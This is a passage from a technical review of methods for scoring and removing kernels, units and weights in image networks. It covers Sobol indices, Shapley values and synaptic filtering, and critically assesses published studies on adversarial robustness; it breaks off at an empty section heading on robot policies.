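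Applying a Sobol analysis to trained weights requires choosing a range for each weight. If every weight varies within 10% of its trained value, the range does not include zero, so a small index does not show that the weight is safe to delete. The parameters must also be independent, so Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli exclude those tied together by a constraint. Finally, the method samples changes at random, and Sun and colleagues' results show that random changes reveal little about the worst one. A set of weights could therefore have low Sobol indices even if changing them together in a particular direction would be disastrous.

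There is no single correct global measure, either. De Lozzo and Marrel also tried the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which measures any form of statistical dependence between an input and the result. In the example with a = 2, X₂ received 77.8% of the combined score and X₁ received 22.2%, whereas the total Sobol indices rank X₁ higher.

A full analysis of single weights would take too much computation in any case. De Lozzo and Marrel say that reliable estimates need many thousands of runs, and that the number grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Suppose that 1,000 runs per weight are enough and that one run, a pass over a test set, takes a second. A network with a million weights then needs a billion runs, or about 32 years of computing. If each run includes a 20-step attack to estimate the robust loss, the total exceeds 600 years. Spreading the runs over many machines shortens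 the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation, and many networks have thousands of times more weights. For the 96 kernels of the small MNIST network, however, the same assumptions give 96,000 runs, or about 27 hours without attacks.

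## Removing kernels one at a time, in groups and by Shapley value

A convolutional layer may have only 16 or 64 kernels, few enough to remove each one in turn and measure the change in loss directly instead of estimating it from derivatives. This gives the exact effect of each removal, however nonlinear the loss is, but still leaves out interactions between kernels.

### Fragile and null kernels

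Pravin and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then removed kernels one at a time from the first convolutional layer. They chose this layer because all later layers depend on it. They measured accuracy on clean images after each removal and took the mean over all removals. They call a kernel fragile if accuracy without it is below that mean, and null if it is above.

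A kernel is "fragile" in this sense if the network needs it for clean images. Pravin and colleagues then attacked each test image with FGSM, passed the clean and attacked versions through the first layer, and measured the distance between each kernel's two outputs. If the average distance was larger for the fragile kernels than for the null ones, they counted the image as an attack on the fragile kernels.

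In one ResNet-50, 37% of the first-layer kernels were fragile, and these moved further on average for about 89% of the images. The paper's results section attributes these figures to a network trained on MNIST for 10 epochs (passes through the training data), but its conclusion attributes them to one trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, so it is unclear which is correct. On CIFAR-10, longer training made the network more accurate under attack and brought the numbers of fragile and null kernels closer together.

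Pravin and colleagues conclude that FGSM targets the kernels with the most influence on the network's performance. There is a simpler possibility. Convolution is linear, so for a kernel w the change in its output depends only on the perturbation:

$$w \star (x+\delta) - w \star x = w \star \delta$$

Here ⋆ stands for convolution. Doubling all the weights in a kernel doubles this distance for every image. If the kernels whose removal reduces accuracy most also tend to have large weights, the distance would be larger for the fragile group under almost any perturbation, including random noise. Repeating the measurement with noise of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

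The same linearity raises a doubt about their proposed defence. They compress the null kernels and multiply the fragile ones by a factor α of at least 1, so that an attacker would need a larger perturbation to disturb them. But this also multiplies the kernel's response to the perturbation by α, so the signal and the disturbance grow together. They report better robustness in networks with little training, but they tested only against FGSM.

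### What a cut at the mean can establish

Suppose a layer has four kernels and the intact network is 76% accurate. Removing each kernel on its own reduces accuracy to 75%, 75%, 75% and 67%. The mean is 73%, so only the fourth kernel is fragile. The other three are null, although removing any one of them lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

If the four accuracies are instead 75.9%, 75.9%, 76.0% and 76.0%, the mean is 75.95% and half the kernels are fragile. Removing either fragile kernel lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points, or ten of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

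Splitting kernels at the mean always labels some kernels as fragile and others as not, unless they all tie. The share of fragile kernels therefore reflects the shape of the distribution. A few very damaging removals pull the mean down, so few kernels are labelled fragile, whether or not the remaining kernels matter. The labels can also change during training. Pravin and colleagues found that some kernels were fragile at every stage they checked and others at only one.

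Comparing each removal with the intact network, with a margin for sampling error, would give the labels a fixed meaning. Duplicate kernels, such as two copies of the same edge detector, would still both count as null. Pravin and colleagues acknowledge that removing several kernels at once would require a different method.

### Neuron sensitivity

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, remove nothing. They measure how much a unit's activation changes between a clean image and its adversarial version. In a convolutional layer, a unit is one output channel. If Fᵢ(x) is the output of unit i for image x, and it contains d numbers, the sensitivity over N pairs of images is

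$$\sigma_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{d}\,\big\|F_i(x_k)-F_i(x'_k)\big\|_1$$

The double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. If a channel has four values and an attack shifts them by 0.2, 0, 0.4 and 0.2, its sensitivity for that image is 0.8/4 = 0.2. The units with the highest sensitivity in a layer are called its sensitive neurons.

A large shift in a unit's activation doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the output. If one unit's activation shifts by 10 and its outgoing weight is 0.001, the next layer's sum shifts by 0.01. If a second unit's activation shifts by 0.1 and its outgoing weight is 5, the sum shifts by 0.5, even though the first unit's sensitivity is 100 times higher.

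Zhang and colleagues compared sensitivity with contribution in the last layer before the classifier of VGG-16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10. In that layer, a unit's contribution to a class score is its activation times its weight. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across the ten target classes and averaged 0.428. Sensitive units tend to contribute more to the wrong answer, but the two rankings differ a good deal.

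To test whether weakening the sensitive units would help, they also multiplied the outputs of the most sensitive 10% by a factor β and, for comparison, did the same to an equal number of other units chosen at random. At β = 0.95, clean accuracy was similar, but the network with weakened sensitive units resisted attacks better. At β of about 0.7, that network's clean accuracy collapsed, while the comparison network could still classify images. The units that the attack disturbs most are also units that the network needs for ordinary images, so deleting them would be a poor defence.

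Adversarial training reduced the sensitivity of all the units. With ε at 8, it raised VGG-16's accuracy under PGD from 0.1% to 37.2% and lowered its clean accuracy from 91.1% to 85.1%. Zhang and colleagues also divided each shift by the size of the clean activation to remove the effect of the layer's scale. In the last convolutional layer, this ratio averaged 1.88 with ordinary training and 0.66 with adversarial training.

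The choice of attack also affects the ranking. The sensitive units in the early layers were largely the same for attacks aimed at different wrong classes, but those in the late layers varied with the target class.

### Swapping attacked channels into a clean image

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, object that sensitivity shows which channels move under attack but not which of them cause the error. To find the cause, they intervene. They run a clean image and its adversarial version through the first convolutional layer, which gives two sets of channels, h and h′. They then replace a chosen set Φ of the clean channels with the attacked ones and run the rest of the network on the mixture:

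$$h^{\Phi} = m\odot h + (1-m)\odot h'$$

The mask m is 0 for the channels in Φ and 1 for the others. Swapping every channel reproduces the full attack. The experiment does not change the weights, so it measures how much of an attack's effect passes through the swapped channels, whereas removal measures how much the network depends on them.

Their main attack was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD designed to depend less on the user's choice of settings. They used only images that the networks classified correctly, so accuracy starts at 100% and a drop of 19% means 19 percentage points. All three networks had ordinary training, and the full attack reduced their accuracy to 0%.

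| Task | First-layer channels | Effect of one attacked channel | Effect of the worst small sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-37 (digits 3 and 7 only) | 16 | Little change in accuracy | Over 70% with seven channels |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | Accuracy falls by up to 19% | Over 90% with three channels |
| Imagenette (photographs in ten classes) | 32 | Large changes in the output | Over 50% with four channels |

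On CIFAR-10 there are 560 possible sets of three channels. Swapping most of these sets had little effect, but a few broke the network almost completely. Single-channel scores can't account for these failures. If swapping the worst channel alone loses 19 points, the separate losses for any three channels add up to at most 57. At least 33 of the 90 or more points lost in these failures must therefore come from interaction between channels.

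Part of that interaction may come from using accuracy as the measure. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 and each of three attacked channels cuts the lead by 0.4. The lead is 0.6 with one channel attacked and 0.2 with two, so the answer stays correct. With three, the lead falls to −0.2 and the network makes an error. Accuracy changes only when the third channel is attacked, even though each channel has the same additive effect on the class scores. For this reason Coppola and Lee also recorded the change in the logits, which are the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities.

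They remark that as more channels are swapped, interactions make the effect of any one channel harder to see. They score a channel by averaging the effects of swapping each set of a given size that contains it, so a harmless channel's score includes some of the damage done by other channels in those sets. Suppose that only the first of three channels does harm when swapped, and that the harm is always 60 points. In sets of two, the first channel scores 60 and each of the others scores 30. With all three swapped there is only one set, so every channel scores 60. In their experiments, the ranking of channels still stayed fairly stable as the sets grew.

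On the CIFAR-10 network they also tried the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients, and HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Both attacks needed nearly all the channels to seriously damage accuracy. The ranking of channel sets by their effect on the logits was nearly the same for all three attacks. Channels whose kernels had larger norms tended to be more vulnerable, as expected from the first layer's linear response.

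### The Shapley value

Removing one kernel measures its effect only when all the others are present, and removing a group doesn't show how much of the damage each member accounts for. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for cooperative games, averages the effect of adding a member to every possible group of the others. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied it to the kernels of image networks.

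Let N be the set of all n kernels, and let V(S) be the network's performance when only the kernels in S are working. V can be accuracy, an attacker's success rate or any other number. The value of kernel i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The fraction gives each possible size of S the same total weight, shared equally among the sets of that size. Equivalently, if every kernel starts off and the kernels are switched on one at a time, φᵢ is the average rise in V from switching on kernel i, taken over all possible orders.

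Ghorbani and Zou switch a kernel off by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images. The later layers then receive a signal of the usual average size, which they wouldn't if the output were set to zero. The other weights stay as they are, because retraining the network for every set of kernels would take far too much computation.

In an example with three kernels, A and B are duplicates that add 1 to V if at least one of them works. C adds 0.5 independently of the other two. V is therefore 1.5 when all three work and 0 when none do.

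| Order of switching on | Rise from A | Rise from B | Rise from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing one kernel at a time gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.5, which makes A and B look as if they contribute nothing. The Shapley values are 0.5 for each kernel and add up to the full 1.5.

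Shapley's formula is the only one with these four properties. The kernels' values add up to the difference between the full network's performance and its performance with every kernel removed. A kernel that never changes V scores 0. Two kernels interchangeable in every set score the same. If V is the sum of two measures, each kernel's value is the sum of its values for the two measures.

### Sharing credit and predicting removal

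Kernels A and C both have a Shapley value of 0.5, but removing A alone does not reduce robustness, while removing C alone reduces it by 0.5. Shapley values divide the total credit fairly among the kernels, but they do not predict the effect of removing one kernel from the full network.

| Kernels removed | Actual loss | Sum of single-removal scores | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
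| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

This is because the Shapley value is an average, and removing i from the full network gives only one of its terms, the one where S contains every other kernel. That term has a weight of 1/n, which is a third for three kernels but about 0.00006 for a network with 17,216. In the larger network, the value therefore depends almost entirely on the kernel's effect when other kernels are already missing.

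For two kernels the relation is exact. If sᵢ is the loss from removing kernel i alone and I is the interaction between the two, then

$$\phi_i = s_i + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

Every kernel therefore has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both a duplicate pair (sᵢ = 0, I = 1) and a chain of two kernels (sᵢ = 1, I = −1). However, removing one kernel is harmless in the pair but destroys the whole function in the chain.

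Deleting the kernels with the lowest Shapley values can also remove a valuable detector entirely. Suppose a layer has 100 copies of one detector, jointly worth 1, and a separate kernel worth 0.05. Each copy scores 0.01, so all 100 are deleted before the separate kernel. No value is lost until the last copy is deleted, which loses the full 1. Recomputing the values as kernels are deleted prevents this. Once only 19 copies are left, each scores about 0.053, so the kernel worth 0.05 is deleted next.

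### Estimating the values

Coppola and Lee could test all 65,535 non-empty sets of 16 channels. Exact Shapley values for those channels would require testing the same sets plus the empty one. Ghorbani and Zou worked with Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that has 17,216 kernels before its final layer, so many that testing every set is impossible. They estimate the Shapley values from samples and use two shortcuts to reduce the number of samples needed.

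The basic method draws random orders of the kernels and averages the change in V that each kernel makes. In the three-kernel example, A's contribution in a random order is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the standard error of its average after T orders is 0.5/√T. That is 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.005 after 10,000.

The first shortcut is to stop early. The algorithm starts with the full network and removes kernels in the sampled order. When performance falls below a threshold, it stops and gives every remaining kernel a contribution of 0 for that order. This reduces the computation by close to a factor of ten.

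The other shortcut applies when the goal is to find the top k kernels, not their exact values. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each kernel and continues sampling only those whose interval contains the current k-th largest value. Once no interval does, the top k are clearly separate from the rest. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.

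Ghorbani and Zou compared plain sampling with the bandit method on SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 kernels. Plain sampling needed around 100,000 samples per kernel, while the bandit method needed fewer than 10,000 for most kernels. The two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988.

### A few kernels with large effects

On Inception-v3, removing the 10 kernels with the highest Shapley values for accuracy lowered test accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, whereas removing 20 random kernels did not change accuracy. With the top 30 removed, accuracy was no better than guessing. When kernels were ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient-based score, it took twice as many removals to reach that point.

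Ghorbani and Zou also compared Shapley values with one-at-a-time removal for finding kernels that the network needs to recognise one class, such as zebras or police vans, but not for its overall accuracy. In the four classes they present, removing the kernels with the highest Shapley values damaged recognition of the class more than removing the ones that scored highest when removed singly. This would be expected if single removals miss kernels whose function other kernels can partly replace. Ranking kernels by the size of their weights or responses also did worse overall than ranking them by Shapley value.

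The training method affects how much a network depends on a few kernels. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with filter dropout, which randomly switches kernels off during training. Removing the 30 highest-scoring kernels harmed this network less than it harmed the ordinary version, and removing almost half of its kernels, starting with the lowest-scoring ones, did little harm.

### Kernels behind adversarial vulnerability

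To find the kernels that an attacker exploits, Ghorbani and Zou changed the measure to

$$V = \text{attack success rate} - \text{clean accuracy}$$

The attack was PGD with a limit of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, and it succeeded when the network gave the wrong label that the attacker had picked at random. Because Shapley values add across measures, a kernel's score is its contribution to the attack's success minus its contribution to clean accuracy. The highest-ranked kernels contribute much to the attack's success and little to clean accuracy. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking for clean accuracy, which supports including the attack in the score.

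Removing the top 16 kernels, about one in a thousand, reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and clean accuracy from 74% to 67%. Getting the same protection with neuron conductance required removing 20 kernels, which reduced clean accuracy to 53.2%.

The 0.1% applies to the original attack. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that the repaired network is still vulnerable to a new white-box attack, designed with knowledge of the modified network's weights. They also tested black-box attacks, using adversarial images built on networks of other designs, and the success rate of these attacks fell by 37% on average.

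The scores thus identify the kernels that one attack relied on, but a new attack can succeed through other kernels. Accounting for this redundancy would require running a new attack for every sampled set of kernels, which would take far more computation.

The same method can find harmful kernels. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet to classify faces by gender, scored its kernels on a test set balanced by gender and skin colour, and removed those with the most negative values. Accuracy on the faces of black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and accuracy on the original data fell only slightly.

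### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work confirms that Shapley values pick out units that matter, though most of it measures ordinary performance rather than robustness. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) trained small MNIST networks with 200 hidden units, some with a penalty on large weights (a common form of regularisation) and some without. With the penalty, removing the 40 units with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without it, removing the top 40 still left 50% accuracy, so accuracy depended on more units. In networks without a penalty that were only just large enough for the task, the size of a unit's weights barely correlated with its Shapley value.

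They then scored the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight subnetworks, called experts, in each layer and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Removing one expert in the first layer cut average accuracy by 16% from a baseline of 87.8%, while removing the other seven in that layer made no significant difference.

A test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shows that the effect of removing a group is hard to predict. Removing the lowest-scoring expert raised accuracy slightly above its usual 65%, but removing the lowest five reduced it by 4% on average. Removing the lowest 70 reduced it by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert. Interaction between experts could explain why removing the lowest five had such a different effect from removing the lowest one. But Dixit and colleagues computed the scores on simple arithmetic,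 and the experts may matter differently for word problems.

The choice of inputs affects other scores too. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) tests networks that learn a function on each connection instead of a single weight. With the usual importance score, one unit's share of the total was 13%, 27% or 32% depending on the range of the inputs. Shapley values changed less with the range, and pruning by them left smaller errors.

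Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, used Ghorbani and Zou's sampling method to keep a network from forgetting earlier tasks. After training ResNet-18 on each task, they froze the kernels with the highest values and trained the others on the next task. On ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, average accuracy was 79.76%. A method that learns a yes-or-no mask reached 64.00% with the same share of the network per task. The procedure took about 1.24 times the computation of the next-best method that doesn't store old data. Vahedifar and colleagues warn that the scoring step could become a bottleneck in very large models.

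*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values for repair. It replaces sampling with Deep SHAP, which approximates the values in one backward pass by treating the network's nonlinear parts as linear between a reference activation and the actual one. The paper's tool, SHARPEN, selects suspicious layers, then suspicious units within them. To remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network give a chosen answer, it compares each unit's score in the faulty network with its score in a clean one. It then searches for new weights for the selected units, adjusting them together because their effects depend on one another. On attacked inputs, SHARPEN beat an earlier repair tool by up to 5.78% on a score that combines repair with retained accuracy. That result reflects the search as well as the Shapley scores,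 so it is only indirect evidence that the scores found the right units.

One can also test a whole group of kernels directly, without building it up from individual scores. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for circuits, small subsets of a network that reproduce its behaviour. It compares a circuit that provably meets a robustness criterion with one chosen by sampling. For a picture of a bird with noise in its lower part, both circuits kept the same three first-layer kernels, and the provably robust one kept a fourth. The three shared kernels gave negative or weak responses where the noise was concentrated. The paper suggests that the fourth helps stabilise the signal there, but presents this as an illustration from one image.

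## Synaptic filtering: fragile, robust and antifragile parameters

Unlike kernel removal, synaptic filtering selects weights by value, removing every weight in a chosen range regardless of which kernel it belongs to. Pravin and colleagues describe the method in *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, the successor to their study of fragile kernels. They apply it to one layer at a time or to the whole network, and label the parameters "fragile", "robust" or "antifragile" by how accuracy responds. Taleb and Douady use "antifragile" for systems that improve under stress.

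### Three filters

For each layer, Pravin and colleagues divide the range between the lowest and the highest weight into 25 equal steps. At each threshold α they apply three filters:

- The high-pass filter sets every weight at or below α to zero, starting from the lowest weight and moving up.
- The low-pass filter sets every weight at or above α to zero, starting from the highest and moving down.
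- The pulse-wave filter sets to zero only the weights within half a step of α.

Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.75, so the threshold moves in steps of 0.05. When the high-pass threshold reaches 0, the filter has removed every negative weight, including the one at −0.5, but kept a weight of 0.01. Pruning by magnitude would remove the 0.01 early and keep the −0.5. The filters therefore don't remove weights in any order of likely importance.

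*Fragility, Robustness, and Antifragility in Deep Neural Networks* (Pravin, 2023), a doctoral thesis that covers the same study at greater length, plots accuracy against the share of weights kept. When only a small share remained, the low-pass filter left ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 more accurate on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than the high-pass filter did. Under the definitions above, keeping the most negative weights therefore preserved more accuracy than keeping a similar number of the most positive ones.

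### The baseline and the three scores

After each filtering step, Pravin and colleagues measure accuracy on clean and on attacked test images, and divide each figure by the intact network's accuracy on the same images. Call the results a(α) for clean images and a_ε(α) for attacked ones. They compare both with a baseline b(α), which is the share of weights still in place:

$$b(\alpha) = 1-\frac{\text{weights removed at } \alpha}{\text{all weights in the layer}}$$

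The baseline describes a network that loses accuracy in proportion to the weights it loses. The three scores add up differences over all the thresholds, with Δα = 0.04 for 25 steps:

$$r_{\text{clean}} = \sum_i \big[a(\alpha_i)-b(\alpha_i)\big]\Delta\alpha$$

$$r_{\text{adv}} = \sum_i \big[a_\varepsilon(\alpha_i)-b(\alpha_i)\big]\Delta\alpha$$

$$r_{\text{diff}} = \sum_i \big[a_\varepsilon(\alpha_i)-a(\alpha_i)\big]\Delta\alpha$$

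For the clean and adversarial scores, a negative value means the parameters are fragile, a value near zero means they are robust, and a positive value means they are antifragile. The table shows what each label means at a single threshold, where a filter has removed half of a layer's weights.

| Accuracy kept | Score against the baseline | Label | Change from the intact network |
|---|---|---|---|
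| 100% | +0.5 | Antifragile | 0 |
| 80% | +0.3 | Antifragile | −0.2 |
| 50% | 0 | Robust | −0.5 |
| 20% | −0.3 | Fragile | −0.8 |

None of these filtered networks is better than the intact one. If removing half of a layer's weights lowers the network's accuracy by a fifth, the layer still counts as antifragile, because the baseline is a drop of half. The label means that accuracy falls more slowly than the number of weights, which one would expect of any layer with redundant weights. *Fragility, robustness, and antifragility in deep neural networks* (Ojha, 2024), a set of slides by one of the co-authors, states that perturbing antifragile parameters improves performance, but a positive score doesn't establish that. The thesis also suggests removing antifragile parameters to make networks smaller, and this use fits the score much better.

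"Robust" is just as far from its ordinary meaning. A layer counts as robust when it scores zero, which happens if losing half its weights halves the accuracy. In their conclusion, Pravin and colleagues describe robust parameters as ones that keep performance within a tolerance, for example 2%, but the performance of a layer that scores zero can fall well outside any such limit.

Summing over thresholds hides more information. The written definitions require a network to stay above or below the baseline at every level of stress, but the formulas only sum the differences. A layer that scores +0.3 at half the thresholds and −0.3 at the other half totals 0 and counts as robust, even though it differs from the baseline at every threshold.

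### Bands of weights

The method gives one score for a layer or a whole network, not one for each weight. Even the pulse-wave filter, the most selective of the three, removes large groups of weights. The layer that Pravin and colleagues use as an example, in the third stage of ResNet-18, has 589,824 weights in the standard design. If these follow a normal distribution whose extremes lie five standard deviations from the mean, each band is 0.4 standard deviations wide. The central band then holds about 16% of the weights, or about 93,000, while the outermost bands hold almost none.

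The weights in a band have similar values but may play different roles in the network, since they come from kernels throughout the layer. The change in accuracy between one high-pass threshold and the next also doesn't isolate the effect of the band in between, because the filter has already removed everything below it. Averaging over many orders of removal, as the Shapley value does, would credit the band more fairly, but synaptic filtering uses only one or two orders.

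Every threshold has the same influence on the score, however many weights lie near it, so a few extreme weights can dominate it. If a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, rescaling a single ReLU unit by a factor of 10 can stretch that range to between −5 and 5 without changing the network's function. With 25 steps of 0.4, all the other units' weights then fall within two or three steps near the middle. At most of the remaining thresholds, the high-pass filter has removed either almost none of the weights or almost all of them. Rescaling can therefore change the score a great deal, which is the same problem a plain derivative has.

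### Results for four architectures

Pravin and colleagues tested ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two smaller designs, SqueezeNet v1.1 and ShuffleNet V2. They trained each on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 images in 200 classes. They trained the networks on clean images only for 100 epochs and scored them every ten epochs. For each combination, they averaged the results over three networks with different random starting weights.

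The attack was FGSM. A fixed ε would damage some networks far more than others, so for each network and dataset they searched for the ε that halves accuracy. This makes the scores easier to compare, but the attack strength differs from case to case. None of the networks had adversarial training, so the scores describe the accuracy that undefended networks retain under attack.

The first convolutional layer and the last layer were fragile in every architecture and on every dataset, for both clean and attacked images. The layers between them varied. The ResNets and ShuffleNet had clearly antifragile layers on at least two of the datasets, while Pravin and colleagues list none for SqueezeNet. Some layers moved in and out of the robust range during training.

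They also applied the high-pass filter to whole networks. The scores of the two ResNets followed a similar course on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet throughout training. On Tiny ImageNet, ShuffleNet went from fragile to antifragile, and SqueezeNet's clean and adversarial scores both converged towards zero. Pravin and colleagues take the agreement across datasets as a sign that some of these characteristics belong to the architecture. They rescaled the scores to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 before presenting them, so the comparison is more of patterns than of amounts, and a reported score of 0.2 can't be read as a share of accuracy.

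### Emptied layers and batch normalisation

At the last high-pass threshold a layer has no weights left. Pravin and colleagues noticed that ResNet-18 could still classify CIFAR-10 images with only slightly lower accuracy after they had emptied certain layers in this way. They attribute this to batch normalisation, the step that follows each convolutional layer in these networks and that they left unfiltered. For a value z in one channel, it computes

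$$\hat z = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{v+\kappa}}+\beta$$

The mean μ and variance v are running statistics stored during training, γ and β are trained parameters, and κ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. When the layer before it is empty, z is 0 everywhere, but the output is not. With a stored mean of 2 and standard deviation of 4, γ = 2 and β = 1.5, the channel outputs 1.5 − 2 × 2/4 = 0.5 at every position.

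Pravin and colleagues conclude that features from the training batches continue to pass through the network. This can only be part of the explanation, because the 0.5 is the same for every image and so can't help the network distinguish a horse from a plane. Information about the image must have reached the later layers by some other route.

ResNets give the signal a route around an emptied layer. Their layers are arranged in blocks, and each block has a skip connection that adds the block's input, or a simple transformation of it, to the block's output. Two of the three emptied layers that Pravin and colleagues present lie on the main path of a block, so the signal can still pass through the skip connection. The third lies on a skip connection, so the signal can still pass through the main path. Batch normalisation may also help by giving the later layers a plausible constant in place of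 the missing signal. One could test how much it helps by emptying the same layers again and also setting the output of the normalisation step to zero.

The low scores of a ResNet's first convolutional layer and final layer partly reflect how the network is wired. These are the only layers that every signal must pass through. Removing all the parameters from either one makes the output identical for all images, so accuracy must fall to chance as the filter approaches the end of its range. The low scores therefore do not by themselves show that training stored anything unusually delicate in these layers. The standard SqueezeNet has neither batch normalisation nor skip connections, which is consistent with its lack of clearly antifragile layers, but it also differs from the other architectures in other ways.

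The effect also inflates the scores of layers with a route around them. If the network keeps 90% of its accuracy when a layer is empty, the baseline at that threshold is zero and the difference is +0.9, which is close to the most antifragile score the method allows. As with duplicate kernels, the layer may still be essential once the other route is gone.

### An attack on a network that no longer exists

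Pravin and colleagues compute the adversarial examples once, on the intact network, and then test every filtered copy on the same images. Filtering changes the gradient that was used to produce those images. If a filtered network does better on them, it may have become more robust, or images computed for the intact network may just be less effective against it.

A model with one pixel can separate the two. The pixel affects the lead of the correct class by two routes. One adds 3 times the pixel's value, and the other subtracts 2 times its value. The overall slope is 1, so an attacker with ε = 0.1 lowers the pixel by 0.1 and reduces the lead by 0.1. A filter then removes a weight on the route that adds.

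| Network | Slope | Effect of the stored attack on the lead | Effect of a new attack on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Filtered | −2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The filtered network appears to benefit from the attack on the stored image, but it is twice as vulnerable as before to an attacker who knows about the change. When Ghorbani and Zou removed the kernels that an attack relied on, the repaired network likewise remained vulnerable to new attacks.

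The remedy is to generate new FGSM attacks against each filtered network, which would add only one backward pass to an evaluation that already requires forward passes.

Even with a new attack, the difference score is biased because each accuracy is divided by the intact network's accuracy on the same kind of images. The thesis gives a clean accuracy of 99.42% for a ResNet-50 on MNIST, and an attack tuned to halve this leaves about 49.7%. If filtering damages the network so badly that it gives the same answer to every image, it will be right about 10% of the time. It has then kept about 0.10 of its clean accuracy but 0.20 of its accuracy under attack, so the difference is +0.10 in favour of attacked images.

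A similar imbalance exists at the top of the scale. Filtering can raise a clean accuracy of 99.42% by at most 0.58 percentage points, but it could in principle double an attacked accuracy of 49.7%. Both imbalances favour attacked images, though the one at the bottom nearly disappears on Tiny ImageNet, where guessing among 200 classes is right only 0.5% of the time.

### The sign of the difference score

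According to the formula for r_diff, a positive score means that the filtered network keeps more of its accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. The accompanying text in the December 2023 preprint states the opposite, that a negative score means better performance on attacked images. The thesis contains the same mismatch.

The rest of the preprint doesn't resolve it. In the review of earlier work, parameters are antifragile if filtering them improves performance on attacked images relative to clean ones, but in the account of retraining, they are antifragile if performance is higher on clean images than on attacked ones. The most likely cause is a slip in notation, since the thesis also swaps the baseline and the filtered network in its formal definitions of fragility and antifragility, an error the preprint corrects.

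Pravin and colleagues report that some SqueezeNet layers, on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, kept more accuracy on attacked images, and that some layers in both ResNets and in ShuffleNet kept more on clean ones. If they used the wrong sign convention when reading these results from the scores, the two groups of layers should be swapped.

It matters even more for what they do next, because they use the difference score to decide which layers to train. Suppose that filtering leaves two layers with the following shares of accuracy:

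| Layer | Clean accuracy kept | Attacked accuracy kept | Score by the formula | Score by the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Pravin and colleagues freeze the layers with negative scores, which they call fragile, and train the rest. This freezes B if the scores follow the formula, and A if they follow the text. They freeze fragile layers because these are important for accuracy on attacked images, which describes B and supports the formula. But they also describe fragile parameters as those whose filtering does more harm to clean accuracy, which describes A. Anyone repeating the method would need to check which convention their published code follows.

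### Retraining the layers that are not fragile

Selective backpropagation scores the layers at intervals during training and then sets the weight updates of the fragile ones to zero. Pravin and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks trained this way with networks trained normally, under FGSM attacks of increasing strength. The selectively trained networks were more accurate under attack on all three datasets, with larger gains on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet than on MNIST. The researchers plot these results as curves for ResNet-18, but they report improvement for ResNet and ShuffleNet models in the abstract and extend this in the conclusion to every architecture they evaluated.

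Pravin also applied the procedure to a small convolutional network that selects the better of two filters for cleaning up a noisy electrocardiogram. Selective training raised the network's test accuracy from 92.8% to 96.3%, and the thesis reports greater robustness to both FGSM and PGD.

These gains are measured against ordinary training, in which no layer is frozen, so they show that freezing certain layers can help but not that the scores identify the right ones. Freezing any layers limits how far a network can adapt to its training images, which might itself improve robustness. A direct test would freeze the same number of layers at random. Another would freeze layers whose scores have the opposite sign, which would also show how much the discrepancy in the formula matters in practice.

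### Filtering the policies of simulated robots

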